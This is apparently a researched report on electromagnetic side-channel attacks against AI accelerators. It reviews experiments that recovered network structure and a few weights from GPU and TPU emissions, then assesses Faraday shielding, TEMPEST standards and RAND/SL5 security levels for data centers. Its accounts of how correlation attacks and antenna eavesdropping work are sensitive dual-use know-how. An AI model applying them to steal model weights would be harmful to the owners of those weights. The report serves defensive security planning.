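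An attacker may also be able to strengthen the signal. *Even Concrete Walls Can't Stop This Headphone Eavesdropping Attack* (Leong, 2026) describes researchers who beamed radio signals at headphones and landline phones and recovered the sound from tens of meters away. Malware can also turn a computer into a transmitter. Guri (*RAMBO*, 2024) sent data from a computer's memory circuits at 1,000 bits a second, slightly below the limit in the example. *New TrojPix technique uses screen pixels to exfiltrate data from air-gapped computers* (SC Media, 2026) reports a peak of 8.1 million bits a second from malware that used a video cable as its antenna. At that rate, a terabyte would take about 11 days to send.

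These faster rates are consistent with the Shannon-Hartley limit because a deliberate signal can be much stronger than an accidental one. To achieve them, the attacker must first get malware onto the machine. Jaikaran and Benson note that ordinary cyberattacks usually make indirect collection unnecessary. Radio eavesdropping is more useful against a machine with no outside connection, or for a spy service that wants to listen without touching the target.

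## Experiments that read neural networks from their emissions

Several research teams have worked out the structure of a neural network by recording the emissions of the chip that ran it, in some cases from across a room. Weights are much harder to recover. Researchers have recovered them reliably with a probe right above a small chip, but from a meter away they have only narrowed down the possible values of a few.

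A neural network processes data in a series of layers, and its structure is the number, types, order and sizes of those layers. A thief who has only the structure still has to train the model, which is most of the cost. All the experiments below recorded accidental emissions, not signals that planted software deliberately produced.

### Structure from a cable or a bare chip

In 2021, Maia and colleagues held a $3 magnetic sensor within millimeters of the power cable of a GPU running a neural network. A GPU works through a network one step at a time and draws much less power in the brief pauses between steps, so the recording splits into one segment per step. Software trained on recordings from the team's own GPUs then identified each step from the shape of its segment.

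The software got the whole sequence of steps right for 40 of 64 test networks. On average, its answers needed about 12 corrections for every 100 steps. The signal depended on the kind of operation and not on the numbers being processed, so it could not have revealed any weights.

The team also trained new networks with the structures it had recovered. On a standard image recognition test, these did about as well as the originals. The largest scored 91.9 percent, compared with the original's 91.6. But the team trained both on the same data, which a real thief might not have.

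Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *TPUXtract*, studied Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for phones and other devices. They removed the fan and heat sink and put a probe over the chip. Working one layer at a time, their method compares the target's emissions with those of known layers that the attacker runs on the same hardware, so it can handle network structures the attacker did not prepare for in advance. It recovered the structure of several widely used image networks with 99.91 percent accuracy.

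NC State, the team's university, overstated the result when it announced that the technique could "recreate a stolen AI model with 99.91% accuracy." The figure covers only the model's structure, and the team did not recover weights. The Edge TPU is also tiny, using about 2 watts at its rated speed, while a Vera Rubin rack at its highest power setting uses more than 3,000 watts per GPU, including each GPU's share of the rack's other equipment.

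### Structure from across a room

A sensor inside the computer is easy to find, so researchers next tried recording emissions from farther away. In 2022, *CLAIRVOYANCE*, by Liang, Zhan and colleagues, described recordings of an NVIDIA RTX 2080, a gaming card, from 2 meters away, with and without an office wall in between. In both cases, the team could recognize the main layers of two well-known image networks by eye. Short layers looked too similar to tell apart, and networks that processed very small images gave no usable pattern. The team called its results preliminary and said the method could not recover weights.

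In February 2026, Xiao, Feng and colleagues presented a much more capable system in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*. The system, ModelSpy, uses a trained neural network to interpret the recordings. They tested it on five consumer GPUs and 260 networks that were not used to train it, with the antenna normally 1 meter from the computer. ModelSpy correctly identified the type of layer for 97.6 percent of the running time, and 94 percent of the layers' settings, such as their sizes. The recordings lasted about an eighth of a second on average.

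The 97.6 percent figure overstates how complete the recovered structures were, because a long layer counts for more than a short one. When Xiao and colleagues compared the lists of layers instead, ModelSpy's lists needed about 14 corrections per 100 layers overall and about 20 per 100 for ResNet-101, a deep image network.

Accuracy fell quickly beyond 5 meters. With one of the five GPUs, ModelSpy identified the layer type correctly 86.7 percent of the time at 5 meters but only 42.3 percent at 7 meters. In open air, that extra distance weakens a signal by just 3 dB. The limit of about 6 meters that Xiao and colleagues give is therefore due to their equipment, and a better antenna could extend it. In a preliminary test, a larger antenna worked from more than 10 meters away. For the same reason, a small additional loss of signal could have defeated the original antenna at 5 meters, which helps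 the defender.

Ordinary walls did not provide that loss. Through glass, wood or concrete, ModelSpy still identified about 96 percent of layer types correctly, compared with 97.1 percent with nothing in the way. For the concrete test, the listener was in the next room with the receiver in a backpack. Radio noise from a busy WiFi router 1 meter from the computer protected the target more, cutting accuracy to 88.4 percent, though at 2 meters the router made little difference.

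The attacker also needs to know about the target's hardware and software. ModelSpy identified only 70.5 percent of layer types on average when it was trained on one generation of GPU and tested on another. It also did worse when the target used different AI software from the training examples. A spy service could probably buy or rent the right hardware, but it would first have to find out which hardware the target used.

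A network's structure is useful to an attacker mainly for preparing other attacks. Xiao and colleagues used the structures they had recovered to build imitation networks, then designed slightly altered images that fooled the imitations. On one set of test images, the altered versions fooled the real networks about 54 percent of the time, compared with about 31 percent for images designed with a mix of common structures, a difference that matters for systems that read road signs or check faces.

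The structure of a large language model may be less useful to an attacker, because such models mostly repeat one kind of block, which leaves less to discover, and developers of open models publish the details anyway. ModelSpy recovered most of the structure of BERT, an older and much smaller language model. Xiao and colleagues also recorded visible patterns from newer language models, but left models that run on several GPUs at once for future work.

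Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* makes ModelSpy sound more threatening to data centers than the experiments justify. The experiments targeted consumer graphics cards, not AI servers, and the article itself says that ModelSpy cannot obtain weights, training data or source code. A developer's desktop computer in a rented office is a more realistic target, because it closely resembles the test setup and may be within a few meters of a public corridor.

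### Weights from a small GPU

To recover weights, an attacker has to detect how a chip's emissions change with the numbers it is processing. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered weights this way in *BarraCUDA*, using two of NVIDIA's Jetson boards, which are small computers for products such as cameras and drones. They believe they were the first to extract weights from a GPU through its physical emissions. The paper appeared at a major security conference in 2025.

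The attack works because a chip has to compute a layer in stages, multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results. An attacker who knows the inputs can guess a weight, calculate the running total it would produce and predict how the emissions should vary. With enough recordings of different inputs, the correct guess matches the measurements better than the wrong ones. The attacker then moves on to the next weight.

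The team recovered all 9,564 parameters (weights and biases) in the first two layers of an image network from the older board, the Jetson Nano. It recovered 316 weights from the first layer on the newer Jetson Orin Nano. The full network has millions of parameters, so 9,564 is less than half a percent of the total.

These results require an attacker with extensive access. Horvath and colleagues assumed an attacker who could open the device, place a probe over the chip, and study an identical device beforehand. The attacker also had to know the network's structure and inputs, and on the newer board had to choose the inputs. Recording took 10 days on the older board and one day on the newer one. *BarraCUDA* reports that some weights needed as many as 20 million traces.

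After that, extracting each weight took about six minutes on the older board. At that speed, extracting a million weights would take one machine more than 11 years. The work is easy to divide among many machines, so the team thinks a well-funded company or a state could extract a complete network of this size. But a model with a trillion weights would take a million machines more than 11 years, unless someone found a faster method.

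A further obstacle on the newer board was that each running total beyond the first layer depended on four weights at once, so an attacker would have to test about 4.3 billion combinations instead of the 256 possible values of a single weight. The attacker could avoid this by choosing inputs that cancel out three of the four weights, but the team had not established that this would work in deeper layers.

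*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, concludes from *BarraCUDA* that even commercial GPU platforms with secret designs are vulnerable. That conclusion is fair for a device the attacker possesses. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised customers to prevent physical access, which is much easier for a guarded data center than for a street camera.

### Kraken, close to the chip

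In *Kraken* (2026), Horvath and colleagues extracted weights from a network running on the Tensor Cores of a Jetson Orin Nano. Their earlier attack had targeted a GPU's general-purpose circuits, but large AI models rely mostly on Tensor Cores, which are specialized for multiplying tables of numbers.

The team recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small two-layer image network by making better use of each recording. A GPU runs threads, or strands of computation, in groups of 32. The new attack modeled the power use of the whole group, while the earlier one modeled a single thread. The team also combined signals from different moments when the chip used the same weight.

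The attack in *Kraken* typically needed about 100,000 traces to recover a weight, and only about 10,000 in one example using the combined signals. *BarraCUDA* had reported an average of about 300,000 traces per weight on the same type of board, so the typical improvement there is closer to threefold than *Kraken*'s comparison with "millions" of traces implies. The newer attack also had to handle a faster clock and more parallel work.

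The attack still depended heavily on controlling the inputs. As in *BarraCUDA*, each result combined four weights, so the team set three of the four inputs to zero to isolate one weight at a time. The team expects that an attacker who could not do this would need more traces and would have to guess all four weights together.

### Kraken, a meter away

For the distant test, the team ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small open language model from Meta with about a billion weights, on an RTX 4090, a powerful gaming card. They placed the antenna 100 centimeters from the chip, with glass in between. They fed the model 4,000 different inputs and recorded each one 500 times, producing 2 million traces.

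It then tried to identify one weight in each of three weight tables in the model's first layer. The attack ranked all 5,106 plausible values for each weight by how well they matched the recordings. The true value came first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third.

These rankings are very unlikely to be luck, because a random ranking would put the true value in the top 12 only about once in 425 tries, and here it happened for all three weights. The result shows that information about weights leaks at this distance. But Horvath and colleagues present the three weights as examples and give no success rate for a larger sample, so the result doesn't show how often an attacker could use that information.

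An attacker would also have trouble turning such rankings into a working model. The chip adds the contributions of eight weights at a time, and the team assumed that the attacker already knew the first seven. If the attack narrowed every weight to 12 candidates, a group of eight would still have about 430 million possible combinations. An attacker who did not know the other seven weights would also have to guess their combined contribution, which could multiply the number of possibilities by as much as 4.3 billion.

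Language models make this harder because they convert each word or part of a word into a fixed list of numbers before the first layer. An attacker who sends text to the model can choose the words but cannot set individual numbers to zero, so the technique that made the close-range attack manageable does not work. Horvath and colleagues suggest that an attacker might have to force the values with a laser or target the individual multiplications inside the Tensor Cores.

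Results were better at 25 centimeters with no glass than at 100 centimeters, even with half as many traces (1 million instead of 2 million). The team says that exploiting the distant leak is not yet practical, and that metal shielding would solve the problem at that range.

Other information was much easier to pick up. The recordings clearly showed how many tokens (words or parts of words) the model generated, because each one required another pass through the network. They also showed that the model took longer when it handled more requests at once. An eavesdropper could learn how busy a machine was and roughly how long its answers were without recovering any weights.

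### From the bench to the data hall

Structure leaked farther than weights and required less access.

| Experiment | Target | Distance | Access or knowledge needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia and colleagues | Desktop GPUs | Millimeters from the power cable | Sensor inside the computer | Exact sequence of steps for 40 of 64 networks |
| Liang and colleagues | RTX 2080 | 2 meters | Similar GPU for comparison | Main layers of two networks |
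| Kurian and colleagues | Edge TPU | Above the chip | Cooling removed; own models on the device | Structure, 99.91 percent accurate |
| Xiao and colleagues | Five consumer GPUs | Up to about 6 meters | Similar GPU for training | Most of the structure |
| *BarraCUDA* | Two Jetson boards | Above the chip | Structure and inputs | 9,564 parameters and 316 weights |
| *Kraken*, close | Jetson Orin Nano | Above the chip | Structure and chosen inputs | All 288 weights of one layer |
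| *Kraken*, distant | RTX 4090 | 1 meter | Structure, inputs and seven nearby weights | Short lists of candidates for three weights |

None of these targets was a current data center accelerator. Kurian and colleagues list earlier work on NVIDIA's K40, a server card from 2013, but that attack also tapped the computer's internal data connections. It recovered the general arrangement of the layers but not their detailed settings. The tests through walls put the listener in a neighboring room, so they do not show that anyone could read a network from outside a building.

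Researchers disagree about whether the close-range attacks could work on data center hardware. *BarraCUDA* argues that an attacker could extend its method to large GPUs by placing several probes over the chip, at greater cost. *Leaking at the Edge*, in which Pankner, Gnad and colleagues attacked the Edge TPU to recover its users' inputs, says that physical access to small devices allows attacks that are "not feasible in cloud or data center environments." Neither paper tested its claim in a data center. Cooling would be an obstacle, because a chip in a liquid-cooled rack would quickly overheat without its metal plate. An attacker who could dismantle a rack unnoticed could also steal from it in simpler ways.

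The main difficulty in eavesdropping from a distance is the number of chips. If each rack in a data hall takes up 3 square meters, including its share of the aisles, a circle with a radius of 6 meters, ModelSpy's range, would hold about 37 racks, or roughly 2,700 GPUs. If all their signals reached the listener at equal strength, the signal from any one GPU would be about 34 dB weaker than the rest combined. In the ModelSpy test, a single WiFi router noticeably reduced accuracy.

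A receiver right beside one rack would pick up that rack most strongly, but it would still receive the combined signals of 72 GPUs. Operators often split each layer of a large model among many GPUs, which perform the same kind of step at almost the same time. Their combined emissions might reveal the model's structure more clearly than a single chip's would. The weights would probably be harder to read, because each GPU would be processing different ones. Only measurements on a working rack could confirm these two predictions.

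Servers also usually have metal cases inside metal racks. In the distant *Kraken* test, only glass stood in the way, and the walls in the ModelSpy test were glass, wood and concrete, all of which let much of the signal through. Signals can still escape a rack through gaps and along cables, but results from a desktop computer probably overstate how much would escape.

The attacker would also know less about what the machine was doing. An ordinary customer can send chosen text to a public AI service, but the operator decides which machine answers and usually processes several customers' requests together. *BarraCUDA* found that processing 16 inputs at once raised the number of traces needed only from about 300,000 to 500,000, but the attacker in that test knew all 16. Other customers' requests would be unknown and act as noise. ModelSpy works without knowledge of the inputs, which is another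 reason to expect a model's structure to leak before its weights.

Some of these obstacles could shrink as methods improve. Over five years, the distance from which a model's structure could be recovered grew from millimeters to several meters. Much of the recent progress came from better software, which an attacker could apply to old recordings. Model size is a more lasting protection for weights. None of the teams tried to recover encryption keys, so these experiments provide little evidence about that risk.

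### Who could get close enough

The most plausible eavesdropper has a legitimate reason to be in the building. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, warn that rival American and Chinese companies rent space in the same data centers. Sara Shah is a former national security official at the US Commerce Department, and Tal Feldman is a law student and former AI engineer for the federal government. They write that an American company could be training its most advanced models one rack away from a Chinese tenant subject to Beijing's intelligence laws.

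According to Shah and Feldman, colocation facilities make up more than 90 percent of public data centers worldwide but hold only about a fifth of global computing capacity. Most computing power is therefore in buildings without other tenants. The risk is greater for a company that rents a few racks in a city to serve its model than for one that trains on its own campus.

Companies cannot always choose their neighbors in a data center. Chinese and American firms are competing for space in the same Southeast Asian markets, where demand far exceeds supply. Landlords rarely disclose who else is on the floor, so a company may not know that a rival is within ModelSpy's range. A rival may also move in after the company signs its lease.

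A neighboring tenant would have time, which the weight attacks need most. A visitor walking past a rack might record enough to learn something about a model's structure, but recording the traces alone took up to 10 days for the weight attack in *BarraCUDA*.

Technicians are the other group to worry about. Shah and Feldman say that short-term local contractors often do routine maintenance and constantly replace servers. Someone with regular access could leave a listening device near a rack or replace a part with an altered one. An altered part could send far more data than accidental emissions contain, so a corrupt technician would have little reason to rely on an antenna. Radio eavesdropping makes more sense for a tenant who can get close to the equipment but cannot touch it.

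The article mentions that in 2024 the US government, worried about surveillance, closed a Chinese-owned data site near nuclear missiles in Wyoming. The closure shows that the government took the danger of a hostile neighbor seriously, but not that anyone at the site had intercepted signals. The article describes no case of one tenant spying on another.

US rules do little about shared buildings. A January 2025 rule would have required companies to keep model weights on separate servers from other companies' data, but Shah and Feldman consider it effectively dead. Even under that rule, the separate servers could have stood in adjacent racks. Shah and Feldman want minimum standards for building access, background checks and inspection of new hardware, and they urge AI companies to find out who their neighbors are.

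A company can also rent a whole room, which keeps other tenants out of the adjacent racks. In a crowded building, though, another tenant may be just beyond the wall, and ModelSpy worked almost as well through concrete as without it.

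## Shielding a server room

Radio signals that pass easily through concrete barely get through a thin sheet of metal. A metal enclosure can therefore compensate for a lack of distance from eavesdroppers in a crowded building, as long as its doors, vents and cable entries block signals about as well as its walls.

### Why openings matter more than walls

Engineers call a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves a Faraday cage. When a radio wave from the equipment reaches the wall, it drives currents in the metal, and these currents reflect most of the energy back inside. The energy that enters the metal weakens by about 8.7 dB for every skin depth it crosses. The skin depth depends on the metal and the frequency. In copper at 1 gigahertz it is about 2 micrometers, so a sheet 1 millimeter thick would in theory weaken the signal by more than 4,000 dB, leaving too little for any instrument to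 detect.

Lower frequencies get through more easily. The same sheet absorbs about 70 dB of a signal at 300 kilohertz, a typical frequency for a voltage regulator, but only about 4 dB at 1 kilohertz. Steel works better than copper at such low frequencies because it is magnetic.

Real enclosures fall far short of 4,000 dB. IEEE's *Tempest / Data Security* says that a Faraday cage weakens outgoing fields by tens of decibels. Openings account for most of the difference. Currents in the wall have to flow around a gap, which makes the gap radiate like an antenna. A common approximation for a narrow slot is:

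A = 20 × log10(λ / 2L)

A is the attenuation in decibels, λ is the wavelength and L is the length of the slot. The formula does not include the slot's width, so even a hairline crack can leak badly if it is long. At 1 gigahertz, where the wavelength is 30 centimeters, a 15-centimeter slot provides no attenuation. A 1.5-centimeter slot provides 20 dB, and a 1.5-millimeter slot provides 40 dB.

An enclosure usually shields only as well as its leakiest opening. If the walls attenuate a signal by 120 dB and a door seam attenuates it by only 40 dB, 100 million times as much power escapes through the seam as through the walls, so thicker walls would make almost no difference.

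### One honeycomb vent

Air gets in and out through honeycomb vents, which are panels of narrow metal tubes. A radio wave can travel along a tube only if its frequency is above a certain cutoff. Below the cutoff, the wave is too long to fit across the tube and dies away inside it. For a square tube of width w, the cutoff frequency is:

f = c / 2w

Here c is the speed of light. A cell 5 millimeters wide therefore blocks waves below about 30 gigahertz. Well below the cutoff, the attenuation depends only on the tube's depth, d, and its width:

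A = 27.3 × d / w

At 25 millimeters deep, the cell is five times as deep as it is wide and provides roughly 135 dB of attenuation. This shrinks as the frequency approaches the cutoff, to about 129 dB at 10 gigahertz and about 75 dB at 25 gigahertz.

Wider cells let air through more easily but block less of the signal. Doubling the width to 10 millimeters lowers the cutoff to 15 gigahertz. It also halves the attenuation to about 68 dB, unless the designer doubles the depth too.

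These figures describe a single tube. A real panel has thousands, and its frame has to touch the wall all the way around. By the slot formula, a 1-centimeter gap in that contact would limit the shielding to about 24 dB at 1 gigahertz, however good the honeycomb is. A wire through one of the tubes would also defeat the shielding, because a tube with a wire inside acts as a coaxial cable and has no cutoff frequency.

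### Doors, power, coolant and fiber

A door is the hardest opening to keep tight, since its seam is several meters long and people keep using it. Manufacturers line the frame with metal spring fingers or conductive gaskets that touch the door at closely spaced points, which divides the long slot into short ones. The contacts bend, wear and get dirty, so an enclosure that passed its test when new may leak a year later. A small lobby with two shielded doors helps, because one can stay shut while someone goes through the other.

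Power has to enter through metal, so each line needs a filter that passes the 50 or 60 hertz supply and diverts higher frequencies into the enclosure wall. Power Systems Design's *Preserving Information Security at Data Centres*, a trade article, warns that someone with sensitive enough equipment could read data from the mains cable several miles away. The NSA's declassified history gives a more cautious figure of a mile or more, which is still far beyond most fences.

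A filter that passes the mains supply also passes slow changes in how much power the servers draw, so someone monitoring the line outside might still learn when a training run starts or how busy the machines are. Batteries or other equipment between the grid and the servers can smooth out some of these changes.

A metal coolant pipe can let radio signals through the shielding in two ways. Currents can flow along the outside of the pipe, so installers join it to the enclosure wall all the way around the hole. Waves can also travel through the liquid inside if their frequency is above the pipe's cutoff. Radio waves travel about nine times slower in water than in air, which lowers the cutoff by the same factor. A pipe 5 centimeters wide blocks waves below about 3 gigahertz when empty, but only below about 330 megahertz when full of water. Water absorbs some of the energy above the cutoff. A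 designer who needs more attenuation can split the flow among narrower tubes, though the pumps then have to work harder.

Optical fiber is the easiest connection to run through a shielded wall. A cable with no steel armor or metal strengthening wire can pass through a long, narrow metal tube in the wall, and the tube will still block radio waves below its cutoff frequency.

### What dense AI racks make harder

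Filtering the large power supply is one difficulty. Power Systems Design shows a filter for data centers rated at 250 volts and 16 amps, or 4 kilowatts. A Vera Rubin rack at its highest power setting would need 57 of these filters, or a few much larger ones. Filters also lose a little power as heat. If they lost half a percent, that rack's filters would give off more than a kilowatt.

Cooling these racks in a shielded room is less of a problem than it would be with air alone, because liquid carries away most of the heat. Removing 227 kilowatts with air that warms by 15 degrees Celsius would take about 12.5 cubic meters of air a second and very large vents. If liquid removes 90 percent of the heat, the room needs only about 1.25 cubic meters of air a second.

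Hardware at large AI sites fails often, and technicians have to open the shielded enclosure to replace it, which exposes the equipment inside. If each rack is shielded separately, a repair exposes only that rack, but a one-gigawatt site would then have about 5,600 sets of doors, filters and pipe fittings to maintain. If 1 percent of the racks had a worn seal, 56 would leak signals.

Shielding a whole room takes fewer doors and filters than shielding its equipment separately, but it doesn't protect tenants from others in the same room, who are also inside the shield. The wire partitions between tenants add little protection. By the slot formula, a mesh with 5-centimeter holes weakens a 1-gigahertz signal by only about 10 dB. No enclosure stops someone from leaving a recorder inside and collecting it later.

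### How much attenuation is enough

The NSA's specification for shielded enclosures, NSA 94-106, is publicly available. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a post from an AI research institute, reports tests of some enclosures designed to meet it. These enclosures weakened signals between 100 megahertz and 10 gigahertz by about 100 dB, a factor of ten billion in power. In open air, a listener 3 meters away would have to move back 300 kilometers for the signal to weaken as much. MIRI cautions that to match this, an enclosure for AI racks would need complex fittings for airflow, power and optical links, so 100 dB is a goal for AI racks and not yet a measured result.

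The published experiments suggest that much less shielding would stop the known attacks. ModelSpy recovered the structure of neural networks from up to about 6 meters away. A spy service with equipment 30 dB better, roughly what Kuhn allows for a good hidden antenna and repeated signals, would have a range of about 190 meters in open air. A 60 dB enclosure would cut that to about 19 centimeters, and a 100 dB enclosure to about 2 millimeters.

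This calculation treats the target as a single computer in open air. A state may have better methods than any published, and the extra 40 dB is a margin against them. An attacker would have to average ten billion perfectly aligned traces to recover 100 dB, which would take almost four months of recording at a thousand traces a second.

### Inspectable space in a shared building

Distance and shielding both weaken a signal, and their losses in decibels add. Suppose a signal has to lose 70 dB between a point 1 meter from a rack and the nearest place where someone could listen unnoticed. If the inspectable space extends 300 meters, distance provides about 50 dB in open air, which leaves 20 dB for the enclosure. With only 3 meters, distance provides about 10 dB and the enclosure has to provide the other 60.

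A private company's inspectable space usually ends at the nearest public road, because its guards have no right to search a van parked there.

In a city building, an eavesdropper could also be above or below the server room. A tenant on the floor above or a technician in the shared cable shaft may be closer than anyone in the street. The company renting the room may not control the power and cooling equipment. It would need the landlord's permission to install filters or replace a length of pipe, and the floor would have to support the weight of the metal shielding.

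### Keeping red and black apart

TEMPEST engineers call a line red if it carries unencrypted secrets and black if it doesn't. They keep the two apart because a signal on a red line can induce a faint copy of itself in a black one. According to Power Systems Design, the copy can then escape because nobody protects black equipment and cables. It can also get into a nearby radio transmitter, which would amplify and broadcast it.

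In a data hall, red lines would include cables that carry unencrypted model weights and management lines that carry passwords. Black lines would include the cables for lights, fire alarms and temperature sensors, which often run through the whole building. A sensor cable in the same tray as a red line could pick up the red signal and carry it into another tenant's space. Separate trays, shielded cables, and filters where black lines leave the room all reduce this risk. Running a red link over metal-free fiber largely avoids the problem, although the electronics at both ends still radiate.

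Encrypting the data on a red line makes the line black. Jaikaran and Benson point out that an eavesdropper on encrypted data picks up only the scrambled version. The chip that encrypts or decrypts the data remains red, as does an accelerator that computes with unencrypted weights. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they require extra computation, which would be substantial for a large AI model.

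### Government rules for rooms and equipment

US intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive information in rooms called Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs). Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), from 2010, governs these rooms, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) set out how to build them. One stated purpose is to protect against compromising emanations.

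The specifications allow measures to vary by site. An accrediting official weighs the threats, weaknesses and assets at each site, and can accept a nonstandard measure that protects at least as well as the standard one. Exceeding the standard requires a formal waiver, even when the risk seems to justify it. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center also warns that manufacturers' claims that their rooms are ready for approval may be inaccurate. A data center operator who buys a prefabricated enclosure should therefore have it tested on site.

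In 2012 the center removed references to "inspectable space" from its TEMPEST checklist at the request of a government advisory group. The concept is still useful because designers have to know where a listener could be before deciding how much shielding to buy.

NATO's SDIP-27 standard limits emissions from the equipment itself. It has three levels, each assuming a certain distance to the listener. Public descriptions give these distances, but the emission limits are classified.

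| NATO level | Assumed distance to the listener | Loss in open air compared with 1 meter |
|---|---|---|
| A | About 1 meter, such as the next room | None |
| B | About 20 meters | 26 dB |
| C | About 100 meters | 40 dB |

A tenant with a rival on the other side of the wall would need Level A equipment, while a campus with 100 meters of inspectable space could use Level C. These levels apply to individual devices, so meeting them could require redesigning an accelerator rack. An operator can keep using ordinary hardware by shielding the room or the rack instead.

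A private company can copy the published construction methods, but without access to the classified limits it cannot show that its equipment meets them.

Even within the US government, protection is uneven. A 1981 policy made the head of each agency responsible for managing the risk. Jaikaran and Benson could not find a uniform policy across agencies today or tell how closely the Departments of Defense and Energy follow their own rules.

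### Where emanations enter RAND's five levels

RAND (2024) based its five security levels on interviews with 32 experts and a review of published sources. For each level, the report names a kind of attacker and lists measures that should stop it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures that bear on emanations |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None specific |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | None specific |
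| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Searches for unauthorized devices |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Protection against the simplest TEMPEST attacks; no devices near the weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Added noise, time delays and other advanced measures |

The experts disagreed more about side-channel attacks than about most other threats. RAND reports that many people think these attacks can't feasibly leak a full set of weights, but it includes them because they could leak a key.

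### The SL5 draft standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for SL5, RAND's highest security level. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group, published it in March 2026 after working with AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as construction and new hardware. The group wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so.

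The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. With that budget, the attacker could rent the room next door, buy identical racks and record for months.

Thiergart and colleagues divide a site into Red Zones, which can hold protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network connection to that information. They borrow the older red and black terms but apply them to areas instead of individual lines. A Red Zone has continuous walls, floor and ceiling, built to an applicable subset of the ICD 705 rules. It has radio shielding, its own power conditioning and no wireless devices. It can have windows only if a safety code requires them, and those windows must be shielded and must not open.

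Weight Enclaves are the isolated systems inside the Red Zones that work directly with protected weights. They are housed in shielded racks that meet NSA 94-106, so a signal has to get through the rack's shielding and then the room's. If each layer provided 50 dB of attenuation and the signal could not bypass either, the total would be close to 100 dB. Two moderate layers may be easier to maintain than one excellent layer, especially when technicians often open the racks.

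Every entrance to a Red Zone has a lobby with interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind an authorized person. If the builder shields both doors, the lobby also keeps the radio shield closed while people come and go. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times, which makes it harder to hide a recorder inside the shield. Traffic from a Weight Enclave that leaves the Red Zone must run through hardened, alarmed conduit, even if it is encrypted.

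Several decisions that affect shielding are still open:

- The draft does not say which TEMPEST zone a Red Zone belongs to. A zone rating describes how much protection the distance and the building already provide.
- It asks whether shielded racks need the full NSA 94-106 specification or could meet a reduced one.
- It does not settle whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building.
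- It leaves open how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share.

An architect needs the first two answers to size the shielding. For a city building, the last two may determine whether SL5 is possible, since a tenant seldom controls the whole building or its cooling plant.

Compliance would also be hard to prove. Under the draft, operators would have to follow NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92, a 1992 set of laboratory test requirements, but the company's own security officer could certify the site. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether self-certification would give meaningful assurance. An outside test of the finished enclosure would be more convincing.

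### Whether anyone can build an SL5 site yet

In 2024 RAND wrote that Security Level 5 (SL5) was not currently achievable. Sella Nevo, who led that study, argued in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. Nevo proposed small pilot sites that would run finished models but not train new ones from scratch.

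RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that operators could build such sites with proven technology. The sites would have fixed software, few connections and tight limits on who could enter. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The conclusion does not extend to a large training campus, where researchers constantly change the software and technicians replace parts every day.

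Nevo also wants the government to help hardware makers build emission controls into ordinary products. This could eventually reduce the need for shielded rooms, but some of the government's technology for protecting hardware is sensitive, and officials have been reluctant to share it.

### What ordinary standards leave out

Commercial data centers can meet most security standards without controlling emanations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used standards with the needs of a data center that trains frontier models for a single owner. It found that data center standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emanations outside classified settings.

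APC Technology Group's *Electromagnetic Security*, a white paper from a shielding supplier, finds similar gaps in Europe. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive does not specifically mention radio shielding, and guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre sets no performance criteria for emissions. The international standard ISO 27001 leaves the decision to each organization's risk assessment. APC benefits if customers worry about these gaps, but its findings agree with those of the foundation, which does not sell shielding.

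NIST's general catalogue of security controls includes one for emissions, which Thiergart and colleagues use in their draft. Under this control, organizations follow national emissions policies according to how sensitive their information is. That helps an agency with classified data more than a company with commercial secrets.

NIST's July 2026 draft on AI data centers, by Guo and Tomlinson, mentions side channels in connection with customers who share hardware and with the small controllers that manage servers remotely, but it does not mention emanations or TEMPEST. The draft does not cover buildings, but it does cover racks and accelerators, the equipment that radiates.

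Jaikaran and Benson note that FIPS 140-2, the 2001 federal standard for encryption equipment, discussed TEMPEST, but its 2019 replacement, FIPS 140-3, does not. The SL5 draft requires network encryptors that meet FIPS 140-3. Since these devices hold the keys, an operator should test their emissions separately.

### What shielding would cost

MIRI estimates that parts for shielding and related defenses would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight racks. At $4 million a rack, that is about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the racks' price. For the 5,600 racks of a one-gigawatt site, the total would be roughly $25 million to $105 million.

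The real cost would be higher than MIRI's estimate, which assumes mass production and a cheaper design than NSA 94-106 requires. The estimate covers only parts, leaving out installation, guards, inspections and lost computing time. If the racks lose their value over five years and shielding keeps them idle an extra 0.5% of the time, the lost time alone would cost about $22 million a year.

Jaikaran and Benson call hardening expensive, and for most offices it would be. It looks cheap beside AI racks because the racks cost so much, but a security team with a fixed budget still has to consider what else $25 million could buy.

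### Shielding now or closing likelier routes first

Most AI companies probably have more urgent weaknesses than electromagnetic leaks. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most frontier labs were between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. RAND's measures against emanations begin at SL4. A company that has not secured its networks, passwords and staff access would gain little from a shielded room, because a thief could steal the weights remotely.

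Shielding also does not protect everything worth stealing. A later RAND study covers the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An employee can take much of this knowledge to a competitor.

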